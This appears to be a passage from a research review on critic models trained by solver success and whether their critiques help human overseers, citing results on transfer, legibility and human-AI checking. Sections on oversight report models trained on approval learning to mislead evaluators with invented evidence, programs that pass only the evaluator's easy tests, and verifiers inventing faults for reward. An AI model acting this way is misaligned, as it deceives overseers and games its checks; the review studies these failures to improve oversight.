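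Outside programming, Xie and colleagues tested only the verdicts of CTRL's critic. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers that also covers general knowledge, reasoning and maths, the critic picked the better answer 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that some of its judgment carries over, but doesn't show whether a solver could use its advice on those subjects.

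Caddie tested its MuSiQue-trained critics further from their training tasks, on DeepDive's web-search problems and on two parts of τ³, a test in which an agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. The customer-service tasks require conversation and actions such as refunds, which MuSiQue doesn't have. The Qwen3-4B rows change only the task, while the Qwen3.8-27B rows also change the solver.

| Solver | Task | No critic | Prompted critic | Caddie trained with passages | Caddie trained with search |
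|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | DeepDive | 26.95% | 28.91% | 29.10% | 34.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | Shop | 44.69% | 42.50% | 45.00% | 48.75% |
| Qwen3-4B | Airline | 31.25% | 31.88% | 37.50% | 36.88% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepDive | 48.83% | 46.09% | 44.53% | 49.80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Shop | 50.31% | 53.75% | 59.06% | 58.12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Airline | 74.38% | 74.38% | 75.63% | 78.12% |

The critic trained with Wikipedia search did better than no critic in all six rows. The one trained with supplied passages did so in five, but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success on DeepDive by 4.30 points. Its training may have been less suited to DeepDive. In MuSiQue with supplied passages, the evidence is always among 20 passages, so another search often helps. On the open web, another search can also lead the agent away from an answer it has already found.

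Neither the gains nor the loss is very certain. On DeepDive, the one-standard-error ranges around the two averages overlap. The standard errors also reflect only how much the results varied when the agent repeated the same tasks. There were 64 DeepDive questions, 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks, and another set of 20 airline tasks could give quite different results.

Critique-RL's largest gain for a new solver was on TheoremQA, where the reasoning model's accuracy rose from 21.63% to 30.38%, but this gain is also its least convincing. Accuracy rose almost as much, to 29.75%, with the imitation critic, whose verdicts were right only 24.38% of the time. Since 78% of the first answers were wrong, that critic must have approved more than two-thirds of the wrong ones. The solver probably improved because it got another attempt, which may have let it complete unfinished answers. Xi and colleagues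 didn't test a second attempt without a critique.

Qwen2.5-72B is a better test on TheoremQA. It started at almost the same accuracy, 21.38%, and reached only 21.63% with the imitation critic but 23.50% with the Critique-RL critic. Here the additional training did help on a new task with a new and much larger solver.

An advisor may also do no harm on a task it wasn't trained for. Asawa and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on MATH-500 problems with advisors trained for reviews and teaching materials, and its accuracy stayed about the same. This matters to a developer who can't always switch the advisor off, but it isn't evidence that the advisor's skill carried over.

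### Does a critic work best with its own solver?

A critic may produce a smaller gain with a new solver because it had adapted to the old one, or because the new solver has fewer errors to fix. Kim and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing every critic with the same final solver. They used TAISCORE to train three critics from the same 8B model, each with a different solver. They then used each critic to guide Qwen3-8B's revisions, trained Qwen3-8B on the revisions a judge preferred, and scored its new first drafts on WritingBench.

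| Solver used to train the critic | Gain | Qwen3-8B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B before training) | – | 72.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 | 74.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 | 75.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.63 | 75.96 |

The mismatched critics achieved 63% and 76% of the matched critic's gain. Kim and colleagues conclude that feedback learned with one solver can help another, but matching the critic to its solver works best.

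The gains rise with the size of the solver used in training, so another possible explanation is that critics learn more from stronger solvers, whichever solver they later advise. Testing all three critics with Llama-3.2-3B would help to decide between the two explanations. The critic trained with Llama should do best there if critics work better with the solver they trained with, whereas the one trained with Qwen3-8B should do best again if a stronger training solver produces a better critic.

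It is also unclear how much of the mismatched critics' gain came from their training. Qwen3-8B could have improved by learning from revisions guided by an untrained 8B critic, but Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison. Revisions guided by an untrained 120B critic produced a larger gain (3.08) than those guided by either mismatched critic.

Caddie includes a small test in the other direction, from a large solver to a small one. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic with Qwen3.8-27B and used it with Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue with supplied passages. When critiques arrived at step 5, the small solver succeeded 30.50% of the time with this critic and 33.69% of the time with a critic trained on the small solver itself. The matched critic again did better, but only by about one standard error of the difference.

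### Weak critics without outcome training

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weak model can help a stronger one without any training as a critic. If it can, some of the transfer above may have little to do with outcome rewards. They used frozen models. The strong model answered, the weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it.

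On the 60 maths problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems, with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 40.00% by itself. With a 3.8B critic, the accuracy of Phi-4, a 14B model, rose from 50.51% to 51.99% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It rose much more, from 61.61% to 72.11%, on IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions such as a word limit.

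The IFEval gain may come mostly from revising. Jin and colleagues found that at least one of 16 answers was right 77.82% of the time without critiques and 90.76% with them. They then reused a single critique per problem for all 16 answers, choosing one that had made a right answer wrong if they could find one. The rate was still 87.99%, which preserved almost four-fifths of the gain. They didn't test revision without a critique, so we can't tell how much a simple request to check the instructions would have achieved.

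On GPQA Diamond, the content of the critique mattered more. The rate was 83.84% without critiques, 92.42% with a reused critique that had fixed a wrong answer, and 83.33% with one that had made a right answer wrong. Jin and colleagues take the success of the good critiques as a sign that the guidance in them applies to different answers. But they reused each critique only on the problem it was written for, so a critique that named the right option would have worked just as well.

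The strong model was also trained to work without the critic. The method keeps a critique only if it leads to a correct revision and passes a relevance check. The solver then learns to make the same word predictions without the critique that it would make after reading it. The outcome signal is therefore used to select critiques rather than to train the critic. Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.60% to a peak of 68.74%. A 4B model's accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the end of training.

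### What carries over?

A critic could help a new solver because it has learned to diagnose errors, because it has learned what the task requires, or because it supplies answers (solution handover). It could also have learned advice that suits one solver's habits and is less useful to others. Each possibility would lead to a different pattern of transfer.

| What the critic learned | New solver, same task | Same solver, new task | Much stronger solver |
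|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis | Helps | Helps | Helps if the critic can still find the errors |
| The task's conventions | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps if the solver doesn't know them |
| To supply answers | Helps if the solver copies them | Helps if the critic can solve the task | Helps only where the critic knows more |
| One solver's habits | Helps less, or harms | May help | May harm |

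Task conventions explain some results well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, like GPT-4o mini, could use what the review advisor had learned about each user's preferred length. Conventions may also matter in MuSiQue, which counts an answer as right only if it matches a reference answer, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Kimi K3 scored lower there than the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, so it may have lost points for the form of its answers. If so, a critic that had learned the accepted form would help it a lot. Polezhaev and colleagues don't report how many of Kimi K3's new successes came from correcting the form of an answer.

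Critics trained on MuSiQue also helped with customer service, which conventions can't explain. In one shop task, a customer wanted an order sent to a new address and a watch exchanged for one with a metal strap. Exchanging the watch first locks the address. With the untrained critic's advice, the agent exchanged the watch first and had to pass the customer to a human. Caddie's advice listed the address first, and both changes succeeded. MuSiQue has no orders or addresses, so whatever helped was more general, such as keeping track of what remains to be done. However, Polezhaev and colleagues chose this example to illustrate good advice, and Caddie may have put the address first by luck.

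Supplied answers probably don't explain the MuSiQue results, since the agent still has to find evidence after most critiques. They could explain more of the transfer in maths, where the critic is given the whole problem. But if Critique-RL's 7B critic mostly supplied answers, it should help a 72B solver very little, because that solver can already produce most of them. The 72B solver's small gain on MATH-500 fits this explanation, but it also fits a critic that diagnoses errors but misses the harder ones.

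The best evidence about solvers' habits comes from Polezhaev and colleagues' analysis of DeepDive. Qwen3-4B tends to stop before it has enough evidence, and it gained most when the critic told it what to search for. Qwen3.8-27B tends to keep searching after it has found the answer, and it gained most when told to answer. A critic that had only learned to correct the small solver would keep telling the large one to search. This could be why the critic trained with supplied passages lowered the large solver's success.

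But the analysis used the critic trained with Wikipedia search, which gave both kinds of advice even though it had trained with the same small solver. It could presumably tell from the agent's record whether the agent had already found the evidence, and that ability would then help solvers with opposite weaknesses. The comparison also doesn't prove that the advice caused the gains, because the solver chose when to ask and the critic was more likely to say "answer now" when the answer had already turned up.

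Training conditions may also affect how specialized a critic becomes. Caddie trained its critics on randomly chosen moments in a solver's attempt. When Polezhaev and colleagues let the solver choose when to call the critic during training, the critic did about as well on its own task but transferred less consistently to other solvers and tasks. They suggest that solvers ask for help in different situations, so a critic trained only on one solver's requests sees too few of the situations in which other solvers would ask.

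### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A developer could train two critics from the same starting model, one with solver A and one with solver B, and test both critics with both solvers. Let g(i, j) be the gain of solver j when it uses the critic trained with solver i. The average advantage of a matched critic is

[g(A, A) − g(B, A) + g(B, B) − g(A, B)] / 2

Suppose solver A gains 12 points with its own critic and 8 with B's, while solver B gains 9 with its own critic and 7 with A's. The advantages are 4 and 2, so matching the critic to the solver adds 3 points on average. If one critic were simply better, it would raise the advantage for its own solver and lower it for the other by the same amount, and the two effects would cancel in the average. Kim and colleagues measured this advantage for only one solver.

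The remaining gain could still come from diagnosis, conventions or supplied answers. To separate these, the developer could give the solvers altered critiques:

- A critique of another problem from the same task still contains the task's conventions but no diagnosis of the solver's answer.
- A critique with the answer and any code removed, as in the test for solution handover, still contains the diagnosis.
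- A critique from the untrained model shows how much help was available before training.

Each solver should also revise once without a critique, as a baseline. If a critique written for another problem helps almost as much as one written for the problem at hand, the critiques mostly convey conventions. If the gain remains when answers are removed from the critiques but disappears when the critique belongs to another problem, the best explanation is that the critic is diagnosing errors. Repeating these tests on a second task that neither critic has seen would show whether that ability is general.

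An experiment with agents would also have to control the timing and type of advice. Caddie's training method already returns an agent to the same moment and tries different critiques. The developer could use it to advise both solvers, at random, either to search or to answer, both when they have the evidence and when they don't. This would test whether large and small solvers need different advice, or whether the right advice depends mainly on what the agent has already found.

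## Does feedback that helps a model also inform a human overseer?

The critic wasn't trained with human readers, who differ more from the solver it was trained with than any other model would. Several research groups still present these critics as a step toward scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily judge. Xi and colleagues call Critique-RL a promising approach to scalable oversight. Xie and colleagues compare CTRL's results to weaker models supervising stronger ones, and Jin and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" in their title.

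The term covers two different jobs here. In one, the critic itself supervises a stronger solver and no person has to read the critique. Jin and colleagues' case for weak critics is mostly about this job. In the other, a human overseer reads the critique to decide whether to trust an answer. Improving the answers doesn't do this second job, because someone still has to find out which answers are right. The argument that outcome-trained critics can help the overseer needs four premises:

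1. The critic finds real errors.
2. Its critiques describe those errors truthfully.
3. A person can understand and check the critiques.
4. The skill holds for work that has no answer key or reliable test.

### Are the errors real?

A critic's verdicts can be reliable on familiar problems, but the reward for revisions may not be the reason. Xi and colleagues had critics judge a reasoning model's answers to MATH-500. Approving every answer would have been correct 84.6% of the time. A CTRL-style critic, rewarded only for revisions, was correct 84.8% of the time, and a critic trained with Critique-RL, which also rewards correct verdicts, reached 93.0%. When Qwen2.5-72B was the solver, approving every answer would have scored 79.1%, the CTRL-style critic scored 79.4% and the Critique-RL critic scored 89.2%.

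A solver can still produce a correct answer after the critic gives a wrong verdict, but a human overseer who accepts that verdict has made the mistake the critique was supposed to prevent.

### Does the critique describe the error truthfully?

An outcome reward depends on whether the solver's revision succeeds, so a false critique can receive a higher reward than a true one. Suppose a program fails because it mishandles ties. One critique correctly blames the ties, but the solver fixes the program in only 10% of its revisions. Another wrongly blames the sorting step, which leads the solver to rewrite the whole program, and 40% of these revisions succeed. Training favors the false critique, although the true one would be more useful to a person deciding whether to run the original program.

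Xi and colleagues give an example in which their critic, after its first stage of training, correctly detected an error but gave poor advice, and the revision was still wrong. If the reward had depended only on the revision, this critique would have received none.

The check of 600 critiques described earlier is the most direct evidence on truthfulness. GPT-4o judged 96.2% of the verdicts correct and rated 93.3% of the critiques as high quality, but all 600 had led to a successful repair. Every first answer in the sample was therefore wrong, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have scored 100% on verdicts, and the check can't measure how often the critic faults correct answers.

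Looking only at successful revisions can also make the diagnoses seem more accurate than they are. Suppose only half of a critic's diagnoses are true, and the solver repairs its answer after 40% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. In that case, 89% of the successful revisions would follow a true diagnosis. A random sample of all critiques, including those of correct answers, would be much more informative. An overseer of difficult work also wouldn't have the reference solutions that GPT-4o used.

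### Can a person check the text?

Training a model only for correct results can make its writing harder to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on grade-school maths with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

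Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between a "prover", which writes solutions, and a smaller "verifier", which scores how convincing they are. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then trained either as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or as a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince it. By the end, contractors could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as they could check solutions from before training, and more of the solutions were correct. They were still less accurate than those of a model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

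The game worked with verifiers trained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, though Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. CTRL and Critique-RL train their critics with solvers the same size as the critics. If the result applies to critiques too, such a solver is a poor stand-in for a human reader, because it may be able to use text that a person can't follow.

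Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before answering, can also be useful for training a model without being easy for a person to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) fine-tuned four small models on four kinds of trace. Three of the models did best after training on unedited traces from DeepSeek-R1, but 25 people rated these traces about 3.4 out of 5 for how easy they were to follow. Another 25 people gave about 4.7 to short, correct traces that a program had generated from the relevant facts, yet these traces were among the least useful for training. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models sometimes did better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones.

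Neither experiment used critiques, which may stay more readable because they are usually short. Most critiques from Akyürek and colleagues' outcome-trained critic did stay readable. But a readable critique can still be hard to verify, and only tests with people can show whether it improves their judgment.

### People judging work with AI critiques

Saunders and colleagues' critic and CriticGPT both helped people find flaws, but they had learned from human feedback. Critiques from models without such specialized training can also help. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave 32 graduates exam questions that were too hard for most of them. The table shows how often the graduates chose the right answer when they worked alone, when they read two AI answers, and when they also read two AI critiques of those answers. Each critique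 proposed its own answer, and the last column shows how often that answer was right.

| Test and model | Alone | With AI answers | With answers and critiques | Critiques' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 61.7% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 47.7% |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 61.7% |

The readers did better than they would have by copying a critique's answer, so they must have used some judgment. But most of the improvement came from seeing the AI answers. If each test had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, the critiques added five correct answers in English and only one or two in maths. Adding critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy in all three cases.

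The form of the help matters as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check factual claims with an AI assistant and varied how much of the assistant's work they could see. The study focused on 280 claims about which the assistant was unsure. When the assistant's verdict was right, showing people only search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did no harm, with accuracy at 64.0% with it and 61.5% without. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to between 84% and 86%, when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

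Critics like CTRL's give a mix of diagnosis, advice and verdict. A solver needs the advice, but for a person this mix resembles the kind of help that led to overreliance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, also warns that people who receive a persuasive explanation may simply defer to the AI.

In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, after people had more practice, the unassisted participants had become more accurate. Showing evidence no longer brought a significant benefit, and showing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate.

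People may also treat help as confirmation of what they already believe. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Reading AI arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people grew more confident in the AI's answers after looking online, even when those answers were wrong. This happened whether or not the AI had given them guidance on how to research its claims.

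Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with more optimistic results. They suggest that it succeeded partly because people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. This strategy works less well as models learn what people know. A study of critic-assisted oversight should therefore compare people who read critiques with people who simply accept the AI's answer.

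The AAAI-26 conference attached an AI review to each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members said that one had changed their evaluation. About half of them thought the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, so they can't show whether the evaluations became more accurate.

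Reading the same critique can also make people's errors more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test in which four people rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement may reflect anchoring on the critique, though four ratings are too few to tell.

None of these studies tested a critic trained on a solver's success. A direct test would have people judge the same answers with no critique, with a critique from the untrained critic, and with a critique from the trained critic. Researchers would have to report results separately for true and false critiques, because an average could hide harm from the false ones.

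### Work without an answer key

A critic can misjudge answers to unfamiliar problems even when the problems have an answer key. On TheoremQA, Xi and colleagues' critic gave the correct verdict on only 51.1% of the reasoning model's answers. Because 78.4% of those answers were wrong, a critic that rejected everything would have done much better. If every critique contained a verdict, these numbers imply that at most 31% of the answers the critic approved were right. With Qwen2.5-72B as the reasoning model, verdict accuracy was 46.6% and the corresponding limit was 29%.

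Both solvers still became more accurate after reading these critiques, so a critic can help a solver even when its approval would mislead an overseer.

Without an answer key, developers need another source of reward. For news summaries, Xi and colleagues used a reward model's scores. Training reduced the average gap between the critic's score and the reward model's from 2.77 to 0.98, and the revised summaries scored slightly higher. But this shows only that the critic learned to predict the reward model's scores and give feedback that raises them. If the reward model misses invented facts, the critic can learn to miss them too.

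Research mathematics is closer to what an overseer would face. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent for open problems whose critics review proofs before human referees see them. One critic accepted a proof that rested on an unsupported technical claim, and the referees rejected it. On another problem, the critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees judged correct apart from minor revisions. On a third, a critic that kept its memory of earlier rounds accepted incomplete versions seven times, while a critic without that memory rejected them all. These critics weren't described as outcome-trained, so their mistakes aren't direct evidence against outcome rewards. But they show that an overseer can't treat a critic's approval or rejection as final.

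Results on competition proofs are more encouraging. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it without a reference solution. Their system used many of these checks to search for proofs, and human experts judged that it had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Where it failed, it could usually identify the real faults in its own proofs. A critic can therefore judge new work without an answer key, but this one's training started from scores that experts had given to other proofs.

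### Is helping a solver a better test than pleasing a reader?

Outcome rewards have the advantage that a solver's success at least tests what a critique contains. A confident tone can win a person's approval, but it can't make a broken program pass a good set of tests.

The danger of rewarding approval is well documented. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitated human judgments. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. After training, its answers were barely more accurate, but evaluators accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and more consistent arguments. An overseer would face the same problem with a critic trained to sound convincing.

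Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models misled people far less often when they were wrong, which supports the defense. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding correctness made solutions harder to check. The two findings are compatible because a confusing solution may leave the reader unsure rather than confident in a wrong answer.

But the programming half of the 2024 study shows how much the defense depends on the quality of the tests. As in CTRL, the reward came from running code. The model earned reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues chose to imitate how their evaluators checked programs. After training, evaluators accepted 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but all the tests the evaluator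 had written. The program it wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to reject because its error was easy to find.

An outcome reward measures the quality of a critic's feedback better than approval does only if the outcome is hard to fake. When a model judges the revision, the reward still depends on approval. The case for outcome rewards is strongest on tasks with good tests, where people need a critic's help least.

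### Rewards for two audiences

Shao and colleagues directly reward truthful critiques. They noticed that a verifier rewarded only for accurate scores could give a flawed proof the right score, invent the faults and still earn full reward. They therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became

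R = format × score accuracy × quality of the analysis

Because the reward multiplies its terms, a correct score supported by invented faults earns little or nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning to satisfy the meta-verifier.

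Jin and colleagues add a relevance check to the outcome signal. The check removes vague critiques that preceded a lucky repair, but a relevant critique can still be false. The outcome signal also removes every true warning that the solver failed to use.

A developer could reward both truth and usefulness. Let T be 1 if the critique's diagnosis is true and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if the revision succeeds and 0 otherwise. The table compares four ways to combine T and R.

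| Diagnosis and revision | R | R + T | R × T | T × (1 + R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, succeeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| True, fails | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| False, succeeds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two rewards gives a true but unused warning the same reward as a false diagnosis followed by a lucky fix. Multiplying them removes the reward for the lucky fix, but also for the unused warning. The last formula puts the overseer's needs first, because a false diagnosis never gets any reward, while a true one gets more if the solver can use it. It still needs a reliable judge of T, so the original problem remains for work that people can't judge. Checking one specific claimed fault may be easier than finding every fault, though.

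A true diagnosis can still be hard to understand, so the developer would also need to reward clarity. One option, adapted from Kirchner and colleagues, is to have a much smaller model read the answer and the critique, then judge whether the answer is right. The developer would reward the critic when the small model judged correctly. Training the small model against deliberately misleading critiques would make it harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions a small verifier could check were also easier for people to check, but they did not test critiques.

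People can write feedback that serves both a model and a human overseer if they know what the result should be. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators write critiques that must guide a model from a draft video caption to an accurate final one. A critique that invents a detail, misses an error or doesn't explain the correction won't produce the right caption. But these annotators can watch the video and judge the caption themselves, while a person overseeing harder work may not be able to judge the result.

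Alternatively, the critic could write detailed advice for the solver and a separate, short list of claimed faults for the overseer, with a quoted passage or failing test for each fault and no overall verdict. This would fit Jain and colleagues' finding that evidence helped people without making them rely too much on the AI. But the developer would have to train and test the overseer's version separately, because the solver's success would no longer depend on it.
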